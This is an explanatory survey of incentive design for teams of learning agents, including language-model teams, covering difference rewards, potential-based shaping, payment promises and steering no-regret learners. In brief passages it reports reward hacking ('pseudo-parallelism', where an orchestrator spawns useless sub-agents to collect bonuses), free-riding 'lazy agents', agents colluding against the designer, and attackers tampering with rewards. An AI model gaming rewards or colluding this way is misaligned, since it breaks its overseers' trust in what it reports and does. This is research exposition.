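*Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) proposed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low. The spared agent can collect what the others lose, so the budget still balances. The contract relies on the agents' dislike of risk. It would do little with agents trained to raise their average score, because the team's total pay falls only by the lost output.

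### When the budget matters for AI agents

Holmstrom's theorem assumes that agents are paid out of what they produce. Training reward is a number in a program, so a designer can give each of ten agents a reward of 30 for a joint output of 30, or 300 altogether. Each agent then gains the full 3 that its work adds to the output and loses 1 through effort, so working is its dominant strategy.

The limit applies when the reward is scarce, such as money, a share of a computing budget or paid access to other services. Ten agents that depend on a pool of compute that their joint work refills are in the position of Holmstrom's partners, as are agents whose different principals split one fee. The designer then needs an outside party to absorb the difference, and the pool's owner is the natural candidate.

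A trained agent's reward also penalizes effort only if the designer makes it do so, for example by adding a penalty for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) the agent generates. Otherwise, the reward gives the agent no reason to save effort, even under an equal split.

Designers can choose from a family of rules if the agents' rewards may add up to more than the team's result. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, looked for pay rules that would lead the managers of semi-independent units to report accurately and decide as if they formed a team. Under a Groves rule, each agent receives the team's result plus an amount, possibly negative, that it can't influence. The team reward sets that amount to zero, and the difference reward sets it to −G_−i. Truthful auctions, in which agents have private information, use the same form.

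*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) uses payments of this form to coordinate AI agents. A planner calculates how much a small change in each agent's action would change the whole system's loss, and uses that as a price. Each agent weighs the price against its own private costs. Grassi proves that the only equilibrium is then the best joint outcome, and accepts that the budget won't balance. The proof requires the planner to know the system's loss function, which must be smooth and convex. It also requires the agents' actions to be real numbers, such as thermostat settings, which rules out actions like code changes.

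### A public goods scheme for language models

A *public goods game* is a social dilemma for any number of players. Each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool, bears the cost alone and receives an equal share of what the pool yields. Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, based a training scheme for teams of language models on this game. The models act in sequence. Each one sees either the previous model's output or all the earlier outputs, and then writes its own. The last output is the team's answer. Agent i's reward is

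R_i = −ℓ_i + (ρ/n)·C − P·[C < B] + w·(c_i/B)·C

Here c_i is the score of the agent's own output, ℓ_i is the cost of producing that output, C is the score of the final answer, and B is the score that counts as success. Each agent gets an equal share of the final score times a multiplier ρ, minus its own cost. The bracket is 1 if C is below B and 0 otherwise, so every agent loses P when the team fails. The last term is a bonus with weight w that grows with both the agent's own score and the team's.

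Liang and colleagues prove that if ρ, P and w are large enough, the game has exactly one *subgame perfect equilibrium*, meaning joint behaviour that is a Nash equilibrium from every point in the sequence onwards. In it, every agent contributes and the task succeeds. But one of their conditions is that ρ/n exceeds every agent's marginal cost, which is the agent's cost of producing one more unit of quality. In the earlier example, this corresponds to 3/n being greater than 1, when the agents work anyway. If an agent's contribution raises the final score one for one, the condition removes the dilemma even without the bonus. For ten agents with a marginal cost of 1, ρ must be above 10, so the shared part of the rewards alone comes to more than ten times the final score. This is fine if the reward is only a training signal, but expensive if it is paid in money.

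*Everyone Contributes!* (2025), an earlier preprint, shows the bonus's effect in a worked example where its size depended on the previous agent's contribution. Each of three agents could contribute between 0 and 1 and got back 0.6 of every unit in the pool. In the computed equilibrium, the first agent, which had no predecessor and so no bonus, contributed 0.267, and the other two contributed 1 each. The preprint's proof adds the contributions together, but in the experiments only the last model's score counts, and a better early draft does not necessarily raise it.

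Liang and colleagues used three small models in their experiments: SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 with 8 billion each. They used reinforcement learning to train a separate policy for each agent, and the policy chooses settings that guide the model's output. They tested the teams on general-knowledge questions from MMLU and grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without and with the scheme.

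| Team | Each agent sees | MMLU, without → with | GSM8K, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SmolLM2, Qwen | Previous output | 72 → 78 | 79 → 93 |
| Llama, SmolLM2, Qwen | All earlier outputs | 71 → 72 | 77 → 96 |
| Three copies of Qwen | Previous output | 71 → 78 | 77 → 94 |
| Three copies of Qwen | All earlier outputs | 68 → 80 | 74 → 95 |

A single Qwen model that saw a few worked examples scored 92 on GSM8K. Without the scheme, the teams that included Qwen scored well below that, so most of their large gains made up for the shortfall. The comparison switches the entire scheme on or off, so we can't tell whether the bonus does better than a plain team reward. On MMLU, the order of the models mattered more than the scheme. When each agent saw only the previous output, the scheme gave 78% with Qwen last and 48% when Qwen and SmolLM2 swapped places.

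### Finding out what each agent added

Agents can contribute little even when they gain nothing by saving effort. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, lists free riding under shared reward among the recurring failures of language-model teams. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) describes "lazy agents" as a persistent problem in both older multi-agent systems and those built on language models. Holmstrom's explanation applies only if an agent gains by saving effort, which may not be true of these agents.

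Another explanation is how the agents learn. Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did before a high reward. If A watches site 1 while B does nothing, the team reward of 1 reinforces B's idleness as much as A's work. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) makes the same point about an agent that harms the joint result. These errors average out over many rounds, because the team reward is higher on average when B works, but this can take a long time. Suppose each of ten agents independently succeeds half the time and adds 1 to the team reward when it does. The other nine then account for 90% of the variance in the reward that each agent learns from.

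Ben-Gal and Tong showed that an agent's average learning step stays the same if the designer subtracts from the team reward any amount that doesn't depend on that agent's own output. Signals made this way, including the difference reward, can therefore help only by reducing noise.

Rewarding only the agent whose work gets used teaches agents to get chosen, sometimes at the expense of a better answer. In one of their examples, a router chooses between two agents' answers and picks agent 1's with probability 0.8. If both answers are right, the team would do just as well without agent 1, yet agent 1 earns 0.8 on average. If only agent 2 is right, agent 1's presence lowers the team's average reward by 0.8, but agent 1 loses nothing.

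The noise comes from teammates, so difference rewards should help more in larger teams. Ben-Gal and Tong trained teams of 3-billion-parameter Llama models on GSM8K. In a nine-agent test with a preregistered analysis, agents trained on a contribution signal learned faster than those trained on the shared reward and tolerated twice the learning rate. With three agents, the researchers found no clear difference between the signals. This fits older results from Tumer and Agogino, who tested their method on a marketing problem and on air traffic control in *Multiagent Learning for Black Box System Reward Functions*. They reported a 44% improvement over a team reward and a speedup from difference rewards that grew in proportion to the number of agents.

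The value of estimating each agent's credit separately also depends on how much the result requires the agents to act together. In a small test in *COSAC* (2026), four small Qwen models answered ten science questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. When the team earned its reward for agreeing on the correct answer, estimating each agent's credit separately gave a final reward of 0.910, against 0.838 for training on the shared reward. When the reward depended on each agent being right individually, training on the shared reward did slightly better on average, but the difference was within the margin of error.

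To compute a difference reward, the designer needs to know what would have happened without the agent. This is easy for websites, but in a chain of language models each agent reads what the previous ones wrote, so deleting one changes the input of all the later ones. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that deletion measures the value of having the agent there. It shifts the credit of every message the agent could have sent at that point by the same amount, so the ranking of those messages stays the same, but comparisons between agents may change. Deletion is therefore better suited to deciding whether to keep an agent than to deciding which agent's message was better.

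Their own method, C3, replaces a message instead of deleting it. It resets the run to the moment before the message, inserts an alternative from the same agent, lets the rest of the team finish, and compares the average results. Chen and colleagues tested it on a pair of agents, one that plans and one that writes the solution. With four reruns per message, C3's rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 reruns, and two such references correlated at 0.73 with each other. A model trained on the same runs to predict each message's value had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the pair scored 8.28 points higher when trained with C3 than with the stronger of two existing methods.

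C3 works only if the record of the run contains everything that affects what happens next. If an agent has sent an email or changed an outside database, the designer can't rerun the past exactly, and its guarantee no longer holds. Reruns also cost money. Eight reruns per problem, spread over five messages, give fewer than two alternatives per message on average, which is too few to compare.

### Potential-based shaping

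Designers often add bonuses for intermediate steps because a single reward at the end gives agents little to learn from, but agents can exploit these bonuses. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes "pseudo-parallelism", in which the agent that hands out tasks starts sub-agents that do nothing useful to collect a bonus for working in parallel. The developers of the Kimi models added a separate reward term for finishing to counter this.

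*Potential-based reward shaping* is a way to add bonuses without changing what is worth doing. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the system moves from state s to state s′, the agent gets an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent puts on a reward one step later. Whatever the agent gains by entering a promising state, it gives back on leaving. If we add up the discounted bonuses over a whole run, all the potentials in between cancel. What remains is −Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state with a minus sign, as long as the final state has a potential of zero. No agent can change that total.

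Suppose Φ counts the modules that have tests, and γ is 1. An agent gets 1 for adding tests to an untested module and loses 1 for deleting them. A flat bonus of 1 for every new set of tests would reward an agent for repeatedly deleting and rewriting the same tests.

In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) extended this result from one agent to many. The bonus adds the same constant to an agent's payoff whichever policy it follows, so the agent's gain from any deviation stays the same. The shaped game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the original, however many agents receive bonuses.

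The bonuses can still change which equilibrium the agents learn, because they affect what the agents try early. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in a game where agent 1 first chooses between a safe branch, with a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, the two agents get a reward of 10 if they pick the same action and -10 if they don't. Playing safe is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Devlin and Kudenko ran each version of the game 100 times, for 100,000 rounds each.

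| Bonus | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | To take the risk and match, 72% of the time |
| Potential highest where the agents match | To take the risk and match, 100% of the time |
| Potential highest where they mismatch | To play safe |
| Flat bonus of 30 for a mismatch, with smaller ones on the way | To mismatch |

The misleading potential pushed the agents to a worse equilibrium, but it couldn't make them mismatch, because mismatching isn't an equilibrium. The flat bonus could make them mismatch, because it made a mismatch worth 30 − 10 = 20, while a match was worth 10.

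Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, pointed out that earlier proofs assume the potentials never change. A designer can revise the potentials during training and keep the cancellation if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same one that was credited when it entered.

This kind of shaping may therefore help agents in a stag hunt learn to hunt stag together, since that is already one of the equilibria. It can't help in the tests game, where the only equilibrium is for both agents to skip, because any potential-based bonus leaves that equilibrium in place.

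## Payments that leave one equilibrium

Potential-based bonuses don't change a game's equilibria. To remove a bad equilibrium, a designer has to change what the agents gain by deviating, and in some games it can do this without spending anything. In the two-agent stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag alone gets 0. If the designer promises 3.1 to any agent that hunts stag while the other hunts hare, hunting stag brings 4 when the other agent also hunts stag and 3.1 when it doesn't. Hunting hare brings 3, so stag is dominant for both agents. Both hunt stag, and the designer never has to pay.

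### The price of a promise

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out how much a designer must pay to bring about a joint behaviour. The designer can observe what the agents do and promise them payments that depend on it, but it can't change the rules, forbid actions or fine anyone. The analysis assumes only that the agents believe the promises and avoid *dominated* strategies, meaning those for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better.

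Suppose the designer wants the outcome z, in which each agent i plays z_i. The lowest possible bill is

k(z) = Σ_i max_{x_i} [u_i(x_i, z_−i) − u_i(z_i, z_−i)]

Each term is an agent's deviation gain at z. The designer must pay each agent this amount whenever the agents play z, because otherwise the agent would do better by leaving z while the others stay. The designer must also promise enough to keep each agent playing its part of z when another agent deviates, but it never makes those payments if nobody deviates. The price is therefore zero exactly when z is already a Nash equilibrium.

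Promises can also determine which of two equilibria the agents play. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents, A and B, each choose a fast or a slow server, and sharing a server halves its speed. A's payoff is listed first.

| | B uses the fast server | B uses the slow server |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses the fast server** | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **A uses the slow server** | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

The designer promises to pay A 10 if both use the fast server, and to pay B 10 if both use the slow one. The fast server is now dominant for A and the slow one for B, so they choose different servers and the designer pays nothing.

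This arrangement favours A. To be fairer, the designer could flip a coin, privately tell each agent which server to use, and promise a large sum to any agent that follows its recommendation when the other doesn't. Following the recommendation is then dominant, so both agents follow, the designer again pays nothing, and each agent averages 5. If the agents randomised independently in equilibrium, each would average 3.6. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that this method works for every *correlated equilibrium*, a way of drawing joint recommendations such that each agent does best by following its own if the others follow theirs.

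The tests game is more expensive. When both agents write tests, each would gain 1 by skipping, so the designer pays each of them 1, for a total of 2. The designer also promises a little more than 1 to an agent that writes alone. With a payment of exactly 1 when both write, A gets 3 whether it writes or skips if B writes, so "A skips, B writes" is also a Nash equilibrium. Only the assumption that agents avoid dominated strategies rules it out, and a designer who doesn't trust that assumption should pay each agent slightly more than 1 when both write.

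The designer's total payment of 2 equals the whole improvement, since tests raise the agents' total payoff from 2 to 4. If tests cost their author c and save the other agent b, the designer pays 2c to gain 2(b − c), which is worthwhile only if b is more than twice c. The earlier charge of 2 for skipping tests produces the same behaviour without the designer paying anything. A designer who can't impose fines but already pays the agents may be able to achieve a similar effect by making part of that pay conditional on tests.

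### Changing the rewards of a zero-sum game

Designers sometimes want agents to randomise. Suppose one agent attacks software to find weaknesses and another defends it. If the attacker always picked the same module, the defender would watch only that one, and the other modules would go untested. The designer would rather both agents spread their attention across the modules in chosen proportions. If one agent's gain is always the other's loss, the game is *zero-sum*. All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the first agent the same average payoff, which is the game's *value*.

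Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value*, asked when a designer can make a chosen pair of policies the only equilibrium of such a game, and how little it has to change. Let R° be the original rewards and R the new ones, p and q the target policies of the two agents, and ℓ a measure of how costly the change is. The problem is to

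minimise ℓ(R, R°)

subject to three constraints: (p, q) is the unique Markov perfect equilibrium under R, the game's value lies in a range that the designer chooses, and every reward lies between −b and b. A *Markov perfect equilibrium* is a pair of policies that form a Nash equilibrium in every state at every step, including states that the agents never reach. The designer can't change how actions lead from one state to the next.

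We start with a single-step game, where R is a table of payments from agent B to agent A. A policy's *support* is the set of actions it uses with positive probability. Wu and colleagues prove that a pair of policies (p, q) is the unique equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold.

The first is that a player who switches to another action in its support does equally well, and a player who switches to an action outside it does strictly worse. Against q, A gets exactly v from each action in its support and less from any other. Against p, B loses exactly v with each action in its support and more with any other.

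The second condition is that the matrix

[ R_IJ  −1 ]
[ 1ᵀ   0 ]

is invertible. Here R_IJ is the part of the reward table where both agents use actions in their supports, and the 1s stand for a column and a row of ones. This matrix gives the equations that q must satisfy: A's supported actions all earn the same, and B's probabilities add up to 1. If the matrix is invertible, only one q solves them. If it isn't, either q or p can move slightly in some direction without disturbing the other agent's indifference. A small enough move also keeps the unused actions worse, so there is a second equilibrium.

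Only a square matrix can be invertible, so both agents must randomise over the same number of actions. Suppose the designer wants A to choose between two actions with equal probability while B always plays action 1, and tries these rewards for A:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 0 | 3 |
| **A plays 2** | 0 | −1 |

The target is an equilibrium because A gets 0 from either action, and B loses nothing by playing action 1 but would lose 1 on average by playing action 2. However, if A played its own action 1 with any other probability of at least 1/4, B would still have no reason to switch from action 1 and A would still get 0 from either action, so each of those probabilities also gives an equilibrium.

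Different payments wouldn't help. A will randomise only if both its actions pay the same against B's fixed choice, so A loses nothing by changing its mix. The difference in payoff between B's two actions is linear in A's mix, so if action 1 is best for B when A mixes half and half, it stays best as the mix shifts in at least one direction, and those mixes are equilibria too. To leave only one equilibrium, the designer has to let B randomise too or give up on randomisation. Promises and private recommendations could make the target dominant in Monderer and Tennenholtz's sense, but the other equilibria would still exist, and the designer would be relying on agents to avoid dominated strategies.

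Wu and colleagues prove in their feasibility theorem that the problem has a solution if and only if the two supports are the same size and the range of acceptable values includes a number strictly between −b and b. The value can't equal b, for example, because B could not then lose more from its unused actions than from the ones it uses. In a game with H steps, the supports must be the same size in every state at every step, and the range must include a number strictly between −Hb and Hb. The original rewards affect how much the change costs but not whether it is possible.

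### Extended rock-paper-scissors

Wu and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient by building a game, which they call extended rock-paper-scissors, for any target that meets them. When each support has three or more actions, they arrange the actions in a circle. A's action i loses to B's next action round the circle, beats the one after that, and ties with the rest. The stake when A plays i and B plays j is c/(p_i q_j), where c is a constant that keeps every stake at 1 or below. Rarer pairs of actions therefore have higher stakes. An action outside a player's support loses 1 to every action in the opponent's support.

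Suppose each agent should play action 1 half the time and actions 2 and 3 a quarter of the time each. The construction gives A these payoffs:

| | B plays 1 | B plays 2 | B plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 1** | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| **A plays 2** | ½ | 0 | −1 |
| **A plays 3** | −½ | 1 | 0 |

If B follows the target, A's action 2 earns an average of ½ × ½ − ¼ × 1 = 0, and A's other two actions also average 0. Likewise, each of B's actions averages 0 if A follows the target. If all the probabilities were one third, this would be ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The value of the game is always 0, and a designer who wants another value can add a constant to every entry.

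Replacing the original rewards with this table would usually change them far more than necessary. Wu and colleagues' Relax and Perturb algorithm looks for a smaller change. It first leaves out the invertibility constraint, which is hard to handle, and finds the lowest-cost table that meets the remaining constraints, with unused actions worse by at least a small margin and rewards slightly inside their bounds. These constraints are linear, so standard software solves the problem quickly if the cost function is convex. The algorithm then multiplies the extended rock-paper-scissors table by a small random number and adds it to the result. The target remains an equilibrium because it is one in both tables, and the new matrix is invertible with probability 1. As the margins shrink, the cost approaches the lowest possible.

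For a game with many steps, the algorithm applies the same procedure at each state and step, using a table that includes the expected value of continuing from there. It took about ten seconds on a laptop to handle a one-step game with 512 actions per agent.

The changes can be small. One test started from a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors in which players at equilibrium choose three actions 1/9 of the time each and the other two 1/3 of the time each. To make all five equally likely, the algorithm only had to raise the stake between those last two from 1 to 3.

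The size of a change depends on which entries the designer counts. Wu and colleagues describe a one-time cost, which adds up the changes to all the entries, and a "forever" cost, which counts only changes to outcomes that the agents reach. The two promises in the stag hunt have a one-time cost of 6.2 and a forever cost of zero. In a zero-sum game, the forever cost can be zero for any target outcome without randomisation, even one that wasn't an equilibrium before, as long as the reward bounds leave room. The designer leaves the payment at the target unchanged and makes every deviation worse for the agent that tries it. Monderer and Tennenholtz's designer can't do this, because it amounts to a fine.

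### Rewards from a short list

Real rewards often come from a short list of values, such as grades or a one-to-five rating. In *The Game Changer Problem*, Han, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that two or three values are enough if the target involves no randomisation. Three are necessary and sufficient to make any such target the unique equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. If the game needn't be zero-sum, two are enough for any number of agents. Each agent gets the higher value if it does its part and the lower one if it doesn't, whatever the others do, which makes doing its part strictly dominant.

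A designer who could check what each AI agent did could apply that two-value rule to hundreds of them. Keeping the new rewards close to the original ones makes the calculation difficult. Han and colleagues' algorithm finds the smallest total change exactly, but it has to go through every combination of actions. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint outcomes and 10,240 rewards. Thirty such agents have over 32 billion rewards.

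The same calculations would help an attacker who could tamper with the agents' rewards. Han and colleagues suggest that defenders check for small changes, which would force the attacker to make fewer of them or give up.

### Reward machines

All these schemes pay for the current action or state. A *reward machine* can also pay for what happened earlier. It is a program with a finite number of internal states. At each step it reads the state of the game, updates its own state, and pays each agent an amount that depends on both. Najib and Perelli use such machines for what they call equilibrium design, in which the designer can add rewards to an existing game but not change its rules. The designer has a budget for each step, and its payoff is its long-run average gain after payments.

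Their delivery robot, which has no rewards of its own, shows why payments may need to depend on history. The designer gains 2 when the robot reaches the destination and another 1 if it comes through the left corridor, since the right one is under maintenance. A round trip takes three steps. If the designer pays 1 for every arrival, the robot delivers the goods but earns the same through either corridor. In the worst equilibrium it always takes the right one, and the designer averages (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3 per step. A machine that records the last corridor used can pay only for arrivals through the left one. The robot then always uses the left corridor, and the designer averages (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3 per step.

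A machine with more states can also count deliveries. If it pays 1 after every second delivery, the robot behaves the same way and the designer averages 5/6. Paying after every tenth delivery would give 29/30. The average gets closer to 1 as the machine grows but never reaches it, so there is no best finite machine. Najib and Perelli therefore look for one within a chosen distance of the limit. These savings depend on a robot that maximizes only its long-run average reward and loses nothing by making a trip. If each delivery reduced its reward by 0.6, paying 1 for every second delivery would no longer be enough.

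Najib and Perelli find a machine by adding a player whose actions are the possible payments, so that each machine corresponds to a strategy for that player. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any machine within the budget improves the worst equilibrium by more than a given amount, and coNP-hard to decide the same for the best equilibrium. No known algorithm solves every case of either problem in polynomial time.

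They also claim that both problems are in P^NP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems. For the worst equilibrium, their procedure takes the lowest payoff over all machines and equilibria. One of those machines pays nothing, so this minimum can't be higher than the worst payoff in the original game, and comparing the two won't show an improvement. The claim about the worst equilibrium therefore needs a different argument.

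Their hardness proof for the worst equilibrium also shows a way to remove a bad outcome. The designer pays one agent if two agents' choices match and the other if they don't. If the agents can't randomise, one of them would always gain by switching, so no joint behaviour that leads to the bad outcome is an equilibrium. If they can randomise, they would settle on choosing at random, and the bad outcome would remain.

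### Wrong payoffs and accidental payouts

The formulas assume that the designer knows the agents' payoffs exactly. In the stag hunt, the promise of 3.1 fails if a hare is worth 3.2, because it is then an equilibrium again for both agents to hunt hare. A promise of 4 would be safer, because it guarantees a stag hunter 4 whatever the other agent does. Stag then stays dominant for any hare worth less than 4, and the designer still expects to pay nothing. A safety margin raises the designer's expected payment only when the agents collect the payment in the intended outcome. If writing tests might cost an agent 1.3 instead of 1, for example, the designer has to pay the pair 2.6 instead of 2.

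*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem with a single agent. The designer steers the agent by placing rewards in certain states, as a defender might use decoy machines to draw a hacker away from real ones. Rewards that are optimal in theory can fail if the agent breaks a tie the wrong way, if the designer is slightly wrong about the agent's own rewards, or if the agent doesn't always choose the best action. A small error can matter a lot because the agent's best policy may change abruptly. The paper's solution is to choose rewards that would still work if any of them were slightly higher or lower. Such rewards are guaranteed to exist if the designer could get its best result without spending its whole budget, assuming ties went its way.

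Slack can't protect an exact randomisation in the same way. If the designer knows the rewards only approximately, the games consistent with its knowledge generally have different mixed equilibria, and it can't install the same one in all of them. In games that meet the two uniqueness conditions, though, small errors move the equilibrium only slightly, so the designer can still get an attacker to spread its attention roughly evenly.

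Payments can't always produce the intended behaviour when an agent knows something the designer doesn't. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, an agent knows which of two situations it is in, but the designer sees only its action. To get the intended behaviour, the designer would have to pay at least 7 more for one action than for the other in the first situation, and at least 1 less in the second. Since the designer can't tell the situations apart, it has to make the same promise in both, and no promise meets both requirements, whatever the budget.

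Agents' mistakes can also trigger payments that the designer never expected to make. If each of the two stag hunters hunts hare by mistake 5% of the time, one of them is left alone in 9.5% of hunts, and a promise to pay that hunter 4 costs 0.38 per hunt on average. Larger groups are more expensive to insure. In the earlier ten-agent stag hunt, where a hare brought 12, the designer would have to promise at least 12 to every stag hunter whose hunt fails. One mistake would cost it 9 × 12 = 108. If each agent made a mistake 1% of the time, the designer would pay a little over 10 per hunt on average, compared with the 200 that the ten agents earn from a success.

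### Promises that agents can trust, and exploit

The designer can promise to pay for an agent's action only if it can see that action, so these promises are not possible in Holmstrom's team. An agent could also submit an empty file and collect the payment for writing tests unless the designer checked the contents.

The agents also have to believe the designer's promise to pay. When the designer trains the agents itself, the promise is part of the program that calculates their rewards, so credibility isn't an issue. When the agents belong to different principals, the promise is only as credible as the designer's reputation or an enforceable contract makes it. If the designer never has to pay, the agents also get no evidence that it would. Monderer and Tennenholtz leave open what happens if several designers make rival promises to the same agents.

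Agents that act together can exploit the promises. In the server example, A and B earn 10 between them by splitting up. If both use the fast server, A collects the promised 10 and their total is 16, so A could pay B to join it and both would gain at the designer's expense. Smaller promises prevent this. A little over 1 for A and a little over 4 for B are enough to make the intended actions dominant, and the agents' total is then about 7 if they share the fast server and 8 if they share the slow one, both less than 10. In the stag hunt, a promise of 4 is also safe from collusion, since a lone stag hunter and a hare hunter together get 7, while two stag hunters get 8. If the promise were more than 5, the pair would gain by deliberately having one agent hunt stag alone and sharing the payment.

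Two agents in a zero-sum game can't gain at the designer's expense in this way, because whatever one of them receives comes from the other. They could still agree to play something other than the target if both preferred it for reasons the rewards leave out. With three or more agents, two could cooperate against a third even if the payoffs added up to zero, and the uniqueness results for two players don't cover that case.

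## Whether learning agents reach the intended equilibrium

Even if a payment scheme makes the intended outcome the only equilibrium, agents that start elsewhere still have to reach it. They usually adjust their behaviour a little at a time as they see what happens, and in some games this never leads them to the equilibrium.

### A game that learners circle

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each choose one of two servers in every round. A gets 1 if it is on a different server from B, B gets 1 if it is on a different server from C, and C gets 1 if it is on a different server from A. Each agent otherwise gets 0. The only Nash equilibrium is for each agent to choose either server with probability 1/2, which gives each an average reward of 1/2 per round.

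Now suppose that whichever agent is getting nothing switches servers. If A and B are on server 1 and C is on server 2, A switches. A is now on C's server, so C switches. C is now on B's server, so B switches. After six switches the agents are back where they started. Two of the three get 1 in every round, so each averages 2/3. They never reach the only equilibrium, which would leave them worse off.

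*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) uses this game, which James Jordan introduced in 1993, to prove that no uncoupled rules can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if each game has only one. An agent's rule for adjusting its behaviour is *uncoupled* if it depends on what everyone is doing and on the agent's own payoffs, but not on the other agents' payoffs. The theorem covers smooth rules without randomness, and it holds whether or not the agents are rational or try to improve their payoffs.

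Changing one of C's payoffs shows why. Suppose C gets 1.1 instead of 1 when it is on server 1 and A is on server 2. C is then indifferent between the servers only if A chooses server 1 with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 52.4%. In the new equilibrium, A does this and B and C still choose each server with probability 50%. A must stay at 52.4% in the changed game, because that is the equilibrium. A's own payoffs are the same in both games, so if an uncoupled A drifts to 52.4% in the original game while B and C remain at 50%, it must stay there too, although it should move back to 50%. The same argument applies to B and C, so no agent corrects its own small drifts. The rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink near the equilibrium add up to the sum of these self-corrections, which is zero, so the disturbances can't all shrink.

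Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules do converge in some kinds of game, including two-player zero-sum games and games that the players can solve by eliminating dominated strategies. In a zero-sum game, an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* shows that agents that experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can be certain to reach an equilibrium in which each agent always takes the same action, if one exists. The server game has no equilibrium of this kind.

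Agents with different principals will often be uncoupled, since nobody tells them the others' payoffs. A designer who trains all the agents and knows all their payoffs can avoid the problem by computing the equilibrium and moving every agent towards it.

### What agents without regret converge to

An agent's *regret* is the extra payoff it would have received by using the best single strategy in every round, given what the others did. An agent is a *no-regret* learner if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the server game, each agent averaged 2/3 by switching servers and would have averaged 1/2 by staying on one, so none of them has any regret.

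When every agent is a no-regret learner, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. These are probability distributions over joint actions in which no agent would gain on average by committing to one strategy beforehand. Every Nash equilibrium gives such a distribution, but so do many other patterns of play. In the two-agent stag hunt, both agents could hunt hare forever, or both could hunt stag on odd days and hare on even days, without regret.

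Learners are more predictable when one action is dominant. If an action beats every alternative by at least m, whatever the other agents do, an agent with average regret r can choose something else in at most r/m of the rounds, because it loses at least m each time. In the tests game, a charge of 2 for skipping tests makes writing them better by 1, so an agent with an average regret of 0.05 will skip them at most 5% of the time. A charge of 1.1 also makes writing tests dominant, but only by 0.1, so the same agent could skip them half the time.

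### Paying learners towards a target

*Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies how a designer can use payments to move no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium. The designer can add to the agents' payoffs in each round but can't fine them. The designer knows the game and an upper bound on the agents' regret, and succeeds if the agents' play approaches the target and the average payment per round approaches zero.

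We start with single-step games with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a deterministic target. The designer pays an agent 1 + α if it plays its part while some other agent doesn't, and α if everyone does. The payment of 1 is the kind of promise that Monderer and Tennenholtz used, which the designer doesn't have to pay if everyone complies. It makes playing one's part at least as good as any other action, and the small bonus α makes it strictly better. A larger α moves the agents to the target sooner, but the designer pays more once they are there.

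Zhang and colleagues balance the two by setting α = √ε, where ε = 4nR(T)/T, n is the number of agents and R(T) is the limit on each agent's regret over T rounds, scaled to the range of payoffs. The agents are then off target in at most a fraction √ε of the rounds, and each receives at most 2√ε per round on average. For two agents whose scaled regret is at most √T, ε is 0.008 over a million rounds, so they are off target in at most 9% of rounds and each receives at most 0.18 per round on average. Halving both limits takes sixteen times as many rounds.

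The total payment still grows without limit. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget B is enough for every game and every group of no-regret learners. In their proof, two agents stay at a bad equilibrium unless the current payments rule it out, in which case they choose behaviour that costs the designer more than 1/2. This can happen at most 2B times before the budget runs out, so the agents still count as no-regret learners, and they then return to the bad equilibrium for good. Real learners may be easier to move, but an assumption about regret doesn't exclude agents like these.

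In games with several steps, it matters what the designer can observe. A designer that trains the agents may be able to check what each would have done in situations that never arose, while one that hosts other people's agents probably sees only what they did. The table assumes that regret grows like √T.

| What the designer knows | Largest single payment | Average payment shrinks like | Rounds needed to halve it |
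|---|---|---|---|
| The target and every agent's whole strategy | Constant | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Every agent's whole strategy, but not the target in advance | Constant | T^(−1/6) | 64 times as many |
| The target and the moves the agents made | Grows like T^(1/8) | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

No constant limit on payments works for every game if the designer sees only the agents' moves. The proof uses a stag hunt in which n agents usually act alone, and hunting hare then yields 1/2. Occasionally they play as a group, moving in turn, and the round ends as soon as one hunts hare. The designer must get an agent to switch to stag while the rest hunt hare, without also paying it at the good equilibrium. It can do this only by rewarding the agent when it moves first in a group round. This happens 1/n as often as the solo rounds where hare yields 1/2, so the reward must be more than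 n/2.

Payments alone may not steer agents to a target that involves randomisation. For example, the designer might want two agents to choose unpredictably between A and B, although both prefer to make the same choice. If the designer can also send private recommendations, it can steer agents to such a target, and to any correlated equilibrium.

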